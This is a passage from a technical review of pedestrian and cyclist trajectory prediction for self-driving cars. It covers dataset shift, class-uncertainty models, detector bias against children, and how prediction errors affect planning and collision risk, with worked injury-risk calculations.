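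The Waymo training set was more than twice as large, so Yao and colleagues had expected models trained on it to transfer better. They suggest that the longer history made the task too easy. Waymo chose road users who do something interesting after the first second, so with a five-second history, many of those manoeuvres happen before the prediction starts. Argoverse 2's noisier tracks are another possible explanation. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

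Unlike *UniTraj*, this study covers more than vehicles, but it does not report errors by class. The two datasets have different mixes of road users, so its averages may include some composition shift, which can't be calculated without those errors.

### A controlled test of road-user class

Splitting a single dataset avoids differences in sensors and formats. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (August 2026), Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues split about 45,000 Waymo scenarios. They gave each scenario a score or description, held out an unusual group for testing, and trained on the rest. They compared this with a random split.

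They created three such tests. The first held out the scenarios with the most background road users, which human annotators had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour, and deleted these road users from the test scenes. The second held out the scenarios most relevant to safety, and the third held out unusual road layouts. Averaged over five models, minFDE was 21% higher on the held-out scenarios than on familiar ones in the first test, 11% higher in the second and 13% higher in the third. With a random split, it differed by less than 1%. In the second test, the rate at which forecasts came too close to another road user's true path also rose by 26%.

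None of these tests concerns road-user class. Navarro and colleagues list "agent-type composition" among the shifts that others could add. Testing it would not require new recordings. Researchers could score each scenario by its share of pedestrians and cyclists, train on the 85% with the lowest shares, and test on the rest. They would need to report errors by class, because the larger number of slow pedestrians could lower the overall error even if the forecasts for every class got worse.

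The increases in these tests are much smaller than most of the gaps between datasets. Moving to another dataset changes many things at once, including the sensors and the way researchers selected the scenes, so a large gap is weak evidence about the effect of any one change. Changing the mix of road users within Waymo's data might also have a modest effect, but that is an untested guess.

### Could a car detect the change while driving?

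A car already assigns a class to each road user, so it could detect composition shift by comparing the local share of each class with the share in its training data. If 2% of the training examples were cyclists, 100 road users should include about two. In the Delft mix they would include about 19, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A passing cycling club could also raise the number of cyclists, so the count should cover more than one street. The count would be wrong if the car often mistook cyclists for pedestrians.

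Detecting unfamiliar behaviour is harder, because the car does not yet know what the road users will do next. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, get around this by using movements that the car has already observed. They split each road user's history in half, and an added network forecasts the later half from the earlier one. The score for how unfamiliar the scene is, $S$, is

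$$S=\lVert\nabla_{h}\,L_{\text{past}}\rVert_2$$

where $L_{\text{past}}$ is the loss of that forecast and $h$ is the input to the added network's last layer. A large $S$ means that a small change in $h$ would change the loss a lot. The original prediction model stays as it was, and in their simulator the calculation took three to four milliseconds per step.

They tested the score on a dataset whose test scenes included new cities and new kinds of weather. The score's AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar scene scores higher than a random familiar one, was 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method and 50% for chance.

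An AUROC of 71% is too low for a reliable alarm on individual scenes. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raised a false alarm on 5% of familiar scenes would catch only about 19% of unfamiliar ones. Averaging the scores over many scenes would be more useful, and could show fairly quickly that the car was in an unfamiliar city.

The score was less stable on the vehicle-only first Argoverse dataset. De Vita and colleagues removed turns or fast driving from the training data, then tested whether the score could be used to detect them. The AUROC was between 70% and 79%, but unfamiliar scenes often scored lower than familiar ones instead of higher, as is usual. They suspect that removing so much data disrupted the training. An engineer could not set a threshold without knowing whether unfamiliar scenes would score higher or lower.

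They did not test the score on a different mix of road users. It might miss such a change entirely, because a cyclist who rides like those in the training data looks familiar no matter how many other cyclists are on the street. The method also needs a history long enough to split in half. It had five seconds on the dataset with new cities, but the Delft models received half a second, which would leave a quarter of a second for each half.

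A car could also compare its forecasts with what people did a few seconds later, and keep a separate record for each class. Suppose the miss rate for cyclists doubles from 17% to 34%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the car would need to follow about 36 cyclists to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In Delft that might take minutes, but in a city with few cyclists it could take days. The record would also leave out cyclists who disappeared behind a van before the forecast ended, because their tracks would be incomplete.

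## What happens to road users who fit no standard class?

A prediction model with three classes has to treat an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle, and may therefore forecast the wrong speed. The same can happen when the car misclassifies a cyclist as a pedestrian. In one study, giving the model the probability of every class instead of only the most likely class lowered the average error from 0.69 m to 0.65 m, but raised the error for pedestrians. Other people get no forecast because the car does not detect them. In one comparison, eight detectors missed an average of 44% of children and 24% of adults. Researchers do not seem to have measured whether forecasts are worse for children or disabled people once a car has detected them.

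### Different road users in one class

*The IMPTC Dataset* labels e-scooter riders, wheelchair users and people with prams separately at an intersection in Aschaffenburg, Germany. Its developers tracked pedestrians from frame to frame with a motion model that allows abrupt changes of speed and direction. For cyclists, e-scooter riders and wheelchair users, they assumed movement in arcs or straight lines, with different settings for acceleration and average speed. They therefore modelled wheelchair users as turning more like cyclists than like pedestrians, although a three-class scheme would probably count them as pedestrians.

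The paper does not list speeds or turning rates for each group, so the size of these differences is unclear. Anyone could calculate these figures from the published tracks, but the dataset has only about 2,500 tracks for all five groups of vulnerable road users together and may include very few wheelchair users.

People pushing bicycles are also hard to classify. The IMPTC software recognises a cyclist when the box around a person overlaps enough with the box around a bicycle. Someone wheeling a bicycle across the road could pass this test while moving at walking speed. The software also checks whether the pedestrian or the bicycle motion model fits the track better, which should help distinguish people pushing bicycles from those riding them.

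One alternative is to describe road users by their size. *TraPHic* (Chandra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2018) did this for dense Asian traffic with rickshaws, scooters, motorcycles and carts. Its model uses each road user's length and width, which roughly indicate how tightly it can turn. The model's error was 0.78 m (30%) lower than that of earlier methods on such traffic. However, the model also gave more weight to road users directly ahead, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using size. Size alone would not distinguish a motorcycle from a bicycle very well, since they take up similar space but move at different speeds.

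Leaving out the class would probably make forecasts worse. *Trajectory prediction for heterogeneous agents* concludes that models with class labels generally do better than the same kinds of model without them. It also warns that a dataset's classes can group people who move quite differently, and suggests forming classes from the movements themselves.

### How a wrong label changes a forecast

A car's classifier might give an e-scooter rider travelling at 5 m/s a probability of 0.45 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.15 for vehicle. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, prediction models typically receive only the most likely class. In this case the model would receive "pedestrian", without the 0.55 probability that the rider belongs to another class.

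A road user's class label can affect the forecast in two ways. Trajectron++, a model from 2020, has separate network weights for each class, so the wrong label selects weights trained on other kinds of road user. It also assumes that vehicles cannot move sideways, while pedestrians can move in any direction. If the model predicts a walking speed of 1.4 m/s for a rider travelling at 5 m/s, it will place them 4.2 m ahead after three seconds, when they will actually be 15 m ahead.

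The rider's measured speed is also an input, so the error would often be smaller than this, but the label can outweigh it. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) labeled every road user in a scene as a pedestrian with complete certainty, and their model predicted walking speeds even for moving cars.

In the next frame, the probabilities might be 0.41 for pedestrian and 0.44 for cyclist. The label would then switch to cyclist, and the forecast could jump by more than 10 m although the rider has done nothing new. This can happen when a road user turns, because their appearance changes with the viewing angle. The IMPTC detector's success rate for bicycles differed by about 65 percentage points between front and side views. Using detections of the person as well as the bicycle raised a score for tracking cyclists from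 32.5% to 97.6%.

Ivanovic and colleagues found that 2.1% of the road users and objects in Lyft's dataset changed their likeliest class at least once. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown". Only about 14,500 tracks, less than 0.1% of the total, switched between known classes such as pedestrian and car, but some of those road users were very close. In one case, the software took a pedestrian less than 10 m away, who was waiting to cross, for a car. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the switches, so most wrong labels lasted longer than that. (The test car in the 2018 Tempe crash also kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle.)

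### Using class probabilities

To keep the information that a single label discards, Ivanovic and colleagues built HAICU, a modified version of Trajectron++. With $x$ for the observed movements, $y$ for the future path and $P_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the change is

$$p(y\mid x,\hat c)\ \text{ with }\ \hat c=\arg\max_c P_c\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad p(y\mid x,P_1,\dots,P_K)$$

HAICU receives the whole list of probabilities next to each position and speed. It also uses the same weights for all classes.

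Lyft's data was a poor test because its classifier gave nearly all the probability to one class, even when that class was wrong. The team therefore released PUP, a set of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo with the classifier's unfiltered probabilities. The table gives the average error of the most likely predicted path over three seconds. The middle version of HAICU receives only the most likely class, so comparing it with the last column isolates the effect of the probabilities.

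| Class | Share of PUP | Trajectron++ | HAICU with one label | HAICU with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 81.9% | 0.57 m | 0.55 m | 0.53 m |
| Large vehicles | 12.4% | 0.88 m | 0.85 m | 0.88 m |
| Pedestrians | 4.4% | 0.50 m | 0.58 m | 0.62 m |
| Bicycles | 0.8% | 0.61 m | 0.56 m | 0.54 m |
| Motorcycles | 0.3% | 0.52 m | 0.43 m | 0.47 m |
| Overall | | 0.75 m | 0.69 m | 0.65 m |

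HAICU's overall error is 10 cm lower than Trajectron++'s, but no class in the table improved by more than 7 cm. The rest of the gain probably comes from a sixth class, "unknown", which makes up only 0.1% of the dataset but seems to have a large effect on the overall figure. The 10 cm figure therefore overstates the benefit for most road users.

The probabilities themselves lowered the error by 2 cm for cars and bicycles and raised it by 3 or 4 cm for the other three classes. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the test data would contain only about 75 motorcycles. For pedestrians, both versions of HAICU did worse than Trajectron++, which suggests that sharing weights across classes did more harm than the probabilities did.

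Sharing weights seems to have reduced the error for cyclists in Lyft's data, from 0.64 m with Trajectron++ to 0.51 m with the one-label version of HAICU and 0.48 m with the version that uses probabilities. In Delft, however, Boekema and colleagues' forecasts improved when each class had its own weights. Sharing may help a rare class when it has too few examples to train its own part of the network.

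Ivanovic and colleagues also show how a wrong label can affect a self-driving car's plan. When another car was correctly labelled "car", Trajectron++ predicted a narrow range of paths for it. When the same car was labelled "pedestrian", the range widened sharply and the self-driving car's planned path changed suddenly. This single example does not show how often such changes happen or whether they are dangerous.

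In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) connected both models to a planner that avoids the area where another road user is likely to be. If the predicted position has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, a circle with a 95% chance of containing the road user has a radius of about $2.45\,\sigma$. Tripling $\sigma$ from 0.4 m to 1.2 m would increase the radius from 1 m to 2.9 m, before adding the size of either vehicle. A wrong label that makes a forecast this uncertain could leave the car no room to pass.

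In closed-loop tests, Shah and colleagues found that the car drove more smoothly with HAICU than with Trajectron++, which sometimes made it swerve sharply. Their simulator, nuPlan, has no class uncertainty, so better handling of doubtful labels cannot explain the difference, though HAICU's shared weights might. A convincing test of whether handling doubtful labels improves driving would need a simulator with realistic classification errors.

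*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) feeds the forecaster uncertainty about a road user's position and about which detections belong to the same track. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) forecasts directly from detections to avoid relying on faulty tracks. Neither approach handles road users who fit none of the available classes. Class probabilities do not solve that problem either, because a wheelchair user who is assigned 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist may not move like a mixture of the two.

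### Are some pedestrians harder to detect?

If a car fails to detect someone in every frame, it has no track from which to forecast their path. Prediction benchmarks do not count this as an error, because they start from existing tracks. The studies below measure the share of people a detector misses in single camera images, which is different from the miss rate of a forecast.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four general object detectors and four designed for pedestrians. It used four sets of street images with age labels for 19,524 adults and 591 children. The skin-tone results come from one of these sets, BDD100K, which has labels for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people.

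| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Light-skinned people missed | Dark-skinned people missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
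| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults. The average gap was 20 percentage points, and a child was about 1.8 times as likely to be missed. The two most accurate detectors had the largest relative gap, missing children about five times as often as adults. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63% for children and 38% for adults, though judging from the percentages, only 71 children appeared in the night images.

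An earlier study of older methods, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), found the same pattern. The 33 detectors it compared missed children 1.3 times as often as adults on average, and the best 24 all did worse on children than on adults. The test had only about 40 children, and its photographs did not come from driving.

Body size probably explains much of the gap, because detectors often miss small objects and children take up less of the image. Brandão adds that children appear less often in training images and run or bend down more often. The gap still matters, because children near the road will be small too.

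A real car has more chances to detect a child than these tests allow, because it records the same person in many frames and usually has lidar or radar as well. But a child who is too small to detect in one frame will look much the same a tenth of a second later, so the car tends to miss the child in several frames in a row. It will then most likely forecast the child's path late, from a short history, with less time left to brake.

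The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern tested eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN on BDD100K. They measured average precision, which rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. When a predicted box had to overlap the true box by 75%, the score was 67.1% for light-skinned pedestrians and 55.9% for dark-skinned ones. When the required overlap was 50%, the scores were almost equal, at 92.0% and 91.4%.

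The detectors therefore found both groups about equally often, but drew less accurate boxes around dark-skinned people. If two boxes are the same size and 0.6 m wide, a sideways shift of 9 cm fails the stricter test, while the looser test allows 20 cm. Such shifts could add noise to a track and make the forecast worse, but the study did not test this. Its test set also had only 100 dark-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that a single model's score for that group could be off by 17 percentage points.

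Li and colleagues found no general bias against dark-skinned people in a larger sample from the same dataset. The average gap was 0.4 percentage points and not statistically significant, and three of the general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. These results make a large difference in missed detections unlikely for these detectors, but the boxes around dark-skinned people could still be less accurate, because they counted any overlap above 50% as a success.

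Newer work has examined posture rather than age or skin tone. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. The detectors tended to miss people seen from the side, as someone crossing in front of a car usually is. Hidden legs also made detection harder. At the same confidence threshold, a hidden left knee raised the share of missed people by about 28 percentage points for ALFNet and 7 for Cascade R-CNN. A pram or wheelchair could also hide the legs, but the study does not report results for people using them.

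### Missing evidence for children and disabled people

In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six image datasets and found extremely few children, wheelchair users or people on personal mobility devices such as e-scooters. A detector trained on these images would have few examples of these groups to learn from, and a test on the same images could provide little evidence of how well it detects them.

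There is even less evidence about prediction. Waymo, Argoverse 2 and the Delft dataset do not report separate errors for children or wheelchair users. Detection results cannot show how large those errors are, because a detector might miss many children while the prediction model forecasts the others accurately, or it might find every child while the prediction model fails to predict that one will run into the road. Many prediction models receive the size of the box around each person, so they could learn that small pedestrians move differently, but without age labels nobody can check whether they do.

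If forecasts missed 20% of children, a first test would need only about 250 independent tracks to measure that rate to within five percentage points. Researchers would also need tracks of adults at similar speeds and distances for comparison. Finding 250 wheelchair users in ordinary traffic recordings would be much harder, so testing forecasts for them would probably require recordings made for the purpose.

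## When does a prediction error make the car's plan dangerous?

A prediction error is dangerous when it makes the car react too late to avoid someone who could enter its path. For example, a car doing 40 km/h can easily stop for a pedestrian who starts to cross 24 m ahead. If it predicts the crossing 1.2 seconds late, it hits them at about 21 km/h, and an adult hit at that speed has roughly an 8% risk of serious injury. In simulations, the models with the smallest errors in metres often do not produce the safest driving, partly because a cautious planner can compensate for many bad forecasts. Closed-loop comparisons of prediction models do not seem to report collisions separately for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, so it is unclear whether the high miss rates for cyclists lead to more collisions with them.

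### How does a planner use forecasts?

Many planners choose a path by solving an optimisation problem again and again as the car drives. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, set out the general form. With a simple rule for keeping clear of other road users, it becomes

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}J_k(z_k,u_k)+J_N(z_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k),\quad \lVert x_k-\hat s_{a,k}\rVert\ge d$$

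Here $z_k$ is the car's state $k$ steps from now, $x_k$ is its position, and $u_k$ is its steering and acceleration. The terms $J$ penalise slow progress and jerky driving, and $f$ describes how the car responds to its controls. The last condition keeps the car at least a distance $d$ from the predicted position $\hat s_{a,k}$ of every road user $a$. Some planners replace this fixed limit with a penalty that grows as the car gets closer to a road user.

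Forecasts affect the plan only through that last condition, so a large error about someone far from the car's path can be harmless. A half-metre error can change the whole plan if it puts a pedestrian's predicted position in the lane instead of on the kerb.

Faster road users can affect the car's plan from farther away. At 40 km/h, the car reaches a point 24 m ahead in 2.2 seconds. In that time a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3 m, and a cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers 11 m. At that point on the road, the planner can therefore ignore most pedestrians more than 3 m from the car's path, though not a running child. It still has to consider cyclists who are in a side street.

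Planners also differ in how many forecasts they use. Some take only the most likely path for each road user and rely on frequent replanning to correct mistakes. A contingency planner prepares a plan for each of several possible futures but makes the first few steps identical, so the car can observe more before choosing between them. If a pedestrian at the kerb has a 30% chance of crossing, a planner that uses only the most likely path drives on, while a contingency planner has to start with a move that leaves the car able to brake in time, which may mean slowing slightly.

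### Missed crossings and false ones

The car may hit a pedestrian if the model fails to predict that they will cross. If the model predicts a crossing that never happens, the car brakes unnecessarily, and the vehicle behind may run into it. Suppose the car brakes from 40 km/h at 6 m/s², and a driver 10 m behind at the same speed takes 1.2 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 23 km/h. This is less likely to injure someone seriously than hitting a pedestrian at a similar speed, unless the person behind is on a motorcycle or bicycle.

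A planner has to trade one risk against the other. If the probability of a crossing is $p$, and the costs of a missed and a false crossing are $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{false}}$, braking is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}>(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}},\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed crossing is 50 times as bad as needless braking, braking is justified once the probability of crossing exceeds about 2%. A car that braked hard for everyone with a 2% chance of crossing would make little progress on a busy street, so slowing gently and early is usually better. But a planner that uses only the most likely path doesn't respond to a possible crossing until it becomes the most likely prediction, which could be at a probability near 50%.

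In *Snapshot*, Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give an example in which their pedestrian model, which they also ran on an automated vehicle, wrongly predicted from two observed positions that someone would cross the road. With ten positions, covering one second, the model detected a change in the person's movement that two positions could not show. On average, the longer history reduced the error by only 5 cm, from 0.617 m to 0.567 m, which does not show the effect on a decision to brake. However, waiting a full second for more positions is also risky, because a car at 40 km/h travels 11 m in that time.

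### A forecast that comes 1.2 seconds late

Suppose a car is travelling at $v$ = 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) when a pedestrian 24 m ahead starts walking towards its lane. The car's brakes take effect after a delay $t_d$ of 0.3 seconds and slow it at $a$ = 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2a}\approx 3.3+10.3=13.6\text{ m}$$

If the model predicts the crossing at once, the car stops more than 10 m short. If the forecast comes $\tau$ seconds late, the car covers another $v\tau$ metres at full speed. When too little distance is left, it reaches the pedestrian's line at

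$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^2-2a\,(24-v\tau-v\,t_d)}$$

For a delay of 1.2 seconds, only 7.3 m remain for braking, and the impact speed is 5.95 m/s, or about 21 km/h.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, provide formulas for the risk of injury. They analysed 202 recent crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average height, the risk of a serious or fatal injury at an impact speed of $v$ km/h is

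$$p_{\text{serious}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.460-0.091\,(v-42.79)}}$$

The table combines this with their similar formula for injuries that are at least moderate, such as a concussion.

| Delay in the forecast | Impact speed | Risk of at least moderate injury | Risk of serious or fatal injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Stops 10.4 m short | – | – |
| 0.9 s | Stops 0.4 m short | – | – |
| 1.0 s | 11 km/h | 12% | 3% |
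| 1.2 s | 21 km/h | 25% | 8% |
| 1.5 s | 31 km/h | 43% | 18% |
| 1.9 s | 40 km/h (no braking) | 61% | 33% |

A delay of 0.9 seconds is harmless, but a delay of 1.2 seconds leads to a collision at 21 km/h. The impact speed rises so quickly because a braking car loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance. It is still travelling at about 12 km/h one metre before the point where it would have stopped.

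These risks are for people aged 16 and over, so they may be wrong for children. They also depend on the vehicle's height. Monfort and Mueller found that as impact speed increased from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rose from 9.4% to 52% for a vehicle as tall as a typical car, and from 11% to 91% for one as tall as a typical pickup. At around 20 km/h, height made little difference.

Road safety researchers often call an impact speed safe if it carries at most a 10% risk of serious injury. According to the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), they use this threshold partly because data on lower risks are sparse. By that standard, 21 km/h is a safe impact speed, although the collision in the example would seriously injure about one in twelve adults. The foundation, a British charity, recommends a maximum speed of 20 mph (32 km/h) where cars mix with pedestrians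 or cyclists, and 10 mph where there are especially many of them. At 20 mph, the car in the example would stop about 4 m short even if the forecast came 1.2 seconds late.

Cyclists seem about as vulnerable as pedestrians. Autoliv, which makes airbags and seat belts, puts the 10% threshold at 25 km/h for pedestrians and 20 to 25 km/h for cyclists. The underlying analysis used closing speed, so in a head-on collision the cyclist's speed adds to the car's.

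### Can a score count dangerous errors more?

Some researchers have tried to make prediction scores reflect the effect on the plan. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, keep the usual error for each road user but multiply it by a weight:

$$\text{weighted error}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A} f\big(a,|\nabla_{\hat s}\,c|\big)\cdot\text{error}(\hat s_a,s_a)$$

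Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of road users, $c$ is the cost of the car's plan, and the gradient measures how much that cost changes when a predicted position shifts slightly. The function $f$ turns this sensitivity into a weight. Ivanovic and Pavone fitted the cost function to recordings of human driving to avoid depending on any one planner. This function penalises leaving the lane, sharp manoeuvres, and getting close to other road users.

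They illustrate the score with a vehicle coming straight towards the car. Two forecasts have the same average error, 0.075 m, but one veers into the car's intended path and the other away from it. The sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true path. Their weight for this example is one plus any excess over the true path's sensitivity, so it is 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. The first error therefore counts a third more. (The paper gives 25%, which is how much less the second counts than the first.)

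This weight adds to the penalty when a forecast makes a road user look more threatening than they are, but not when it makes them look less threatening. Wrongly predicting that a pedestrian at the kerb will cross would therefore get extra weight, while failing to predict a real crossing would not, although that error is usually worse. Calculating the sensitivity for both the predicted path and the true path, and using the larger, would correct this.

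Ivanovic and Pavone also sorted the errors of Trajectron++ on nuScenes by how much each road user affected the plan. For vehicles, the most likely forecasts were most accurate for those that affected the plan most. For pedestrians, the full set of forecasts was about equally good for those with strong and weak effects, but worse for those in between. They found that distance is a poor guide to who affects the plan, since the nearest people are often pedestrians on the pavement who have no effect on it.

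A later study of the same model and dataset, *Risk-aware Trajectory Prediction by Incorporating Spatio-temporal Traffic Interaction Analysis* (Thuremella, Ince and Kunze, 2024), is less reassuring. It mapped where moving vehicles and vulnerable road users most often came close to each other. In these riskier places, the pedestrian error after four seconds was 0.856 m, compared with 0.612 m elsewhere. After one second there was almost no difference. Few pedestrians were in the riskier places, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The two studies are compatible because a busy junction also has many pedestrians who are nowhere near the car's path, and the later study's pedestrian errors cover only the most likely forecast.

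A simpler option is to count large errors. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, report how often a forecast is off by more than 1 m. When they changed a model's training to focus on large errors, its average error fell only from 0.210 m to 0.190 m, but the number of cases with an average error above 1 m fell by 35%. A planner would probably benefit more than the 2 cm drop in average error suggests. However, counting gives a large error the same weight whether the pedestrian is walking away from the road or stepping into it.

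### Do better forecasts lead to safer driving?

A closed-loop test can show how prediction errors affect driving, because the simulated car acts on the forecasts. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight prediction models with two planners, using 50 scenarios for each model in each experiment. Average error on a fixed dataset had no significant relationship with driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, the simulated car tended to drive better when it used models with larger errors, a result Tran and colleagues consider implausible.

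Prediction errors were much more closely related to driving performance when researchers measured them during simulated drives instead of against recordings. The researchers' main explanation is that the car's behaviour changes what others do. If a car brakes because of a forecast, a pedestrian may decide to cross, and the path in the recording is no longer the right answer. Counting only the road users who might affect the car's plan also strengthened the relationship, but by less.

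Computation speed also affected the driving score. When the simulation ran in real time, predicting that everyone would keep their current velocity gave a score of 0.753, compared with 0.616 for HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 times as long to run. With thirty times as much computing time per simulated second, the scores were almost the same, at 0.761 and 0.753. These scores average safety, speed and comfort, so they are a poor measure of danger alone. Because the planner rarely collided, the safety part also counted any approach within 1 m as a collision.

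Bouzidi and colleagues report collisions separately. They tested prediction models in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, on 50 scenes in which the car and another road user would have reached the same point within three seconds of each other. The scenes included pedestrian crossings, merges and lane changes. They used two planners, one that considered only the most likely forecast and a contingency planner. "Mini" models are smaller versions with 50% to 86% fewer parameters.

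| Forecasts | minADE in the test scenes | Collisions, most likely path only | Collisions, contingency planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True future paths | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% |
| Simple motion rules | 1.52–2.93 m | 18% | 4% |

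The choice of planner affected the collision rate more than the choice of prediction model did. Excluding runs with perfect forecasts, the average collision rate was 14% with the simpler planner and 5% with the contingency planner. The contingency planner also drove about 12% slower, which may explain part of the benefit. Even with perfect forecasts, the simpler planner collided in 12% of scenes, so better prediction could not have prevented all of its collisions.

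The differences in collision rate are too small to rank the models. The car collided in four of the 50 scenes with MTR (8%) and in one with MTR-Mini (2%). The results show that much more accurate predictions need not lead to far fewer collisions, but they don't rule out a modest benefit.

Systems that learn to drive end to end show a similar mismatch. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares a system's planned paths with those of human drivers. In simulated drives that ended in a collision, the plans were typically 1.2 m from the human path, compared with 2.0 m in drives the system completed. Perhaps avoiding an obstacle sometimes required leaving the human path.

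None of these results shows whether the car hits cyclists more often than other road users. *DriveMamba* (2026) makes this harder to determine because, like earlier papers on end-to-end driving, it merges bicycles with cars, buses and lorries into one vehicle class and leaves pedestrians out of its motion prediction scores. NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that *PrismAD* (2026) uses, gives partial credit when a car slows before a collision, which fits the injury curves better than a simple count of collisions. Its results are already split by type of scenario, so they could probably be split by class too, but this would take many more scenes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 5% for vehicles and 10% for cyclists, researchers would need about 430 independent scenes for each class.

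### How do simulated pedestrians and cyclists move?

nuPlan can either replay the recorded paths of other road users or let them react using the Intelligent Driver Model. That model sets a vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead, so it is not suited to someone crossing a road, and pedestrians probably still follow their recordings when it is on. Bouzidi and colleagues replayed everyone, so that each prediction model faced the same traffic.

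Replaying recorded pedestrians in a simulation can make a car look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the driver in the recording slowed down and a pedestrian then crossed. If the simulated car does not slow down, the replayed pedestrian still walks in front of it, whereas a real one would probably have waited. This may explain some of the collisions that occurred even with perfect forecasts.

Replaying recorded pedestrians in simulation can also hide danger. Suppose a pedestrian waited at the kerb for the recorded car to pass, but the simulated car brakes because it wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will cross. A real pedestrian might think the car is giving way and step out just as it speeds up again. The replayed pedestrian stays on the kerb, so the needless braking looks harmless. nuPlan's collision rate also counts only collisions in which the car is at fault, so it probably leaves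 out most crashes in which someone hits the car from behind.

Tran and colleagues used SUMMIT, a simulator in which pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles all respond to the car. This avoids the problems of replay, but the simulated people follow a programmed motion model. If that model never makes a cyclist swerve around an opening car door, the test cannot show how the car would handle that situation. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that simulated behaviour still differs from real behaviour.

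### Can the rest of the car make up for bad forecasts?

Most prediction errors probably do no harm, because the car makes new forecasts many times a second and one bad forecast rarely decides anything. At ten forecasts per second, the model in the stopping example would have to be wrong roughly twelve times in a row. If only one forecast wrongly predicted a crossing, the car would slow by only about 2 km/h. In the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues, driving with the contingency planner got hardly any worse until the average prediction error in a scene exceeded about 1.3 m.

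Replanning helps less when successive forecasts share the same mistake. A model trained on data without swerving cyclists may keep predicting a straight path until the swerve is well under way. A wrong class label can also last longer than half a second.

Emergency braking is another safeguard. On a dry road a car may be able to brake at 9 m/s² instead of 6, which would stop the car in the example half a metre short even after a delay of 1.2 seconds. But a system that reacts only once someone is in the car's path will be too late to prevent some collisions. A pedestrian who starts 2 m from the path and walks at 1.4 m/s enters it after 1.4 seconds. With the same 0.3-second delay, the car would then hit them at about 22 km/h despite braking at 9 m/s².

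Such a system could fail to help when a cyclist comes out of a side street. A cyclist who is 10 m from the car's path and riding at 5 m/s enters it after 2 seconds, and the car arrives 0.16 seconds later, before its brakes have taken effect. To avoid this collision, the car has to forecast the cyclist's path while the cyclist is still in the side street, or already be driving slowly.

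## What part did prediction play in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists?

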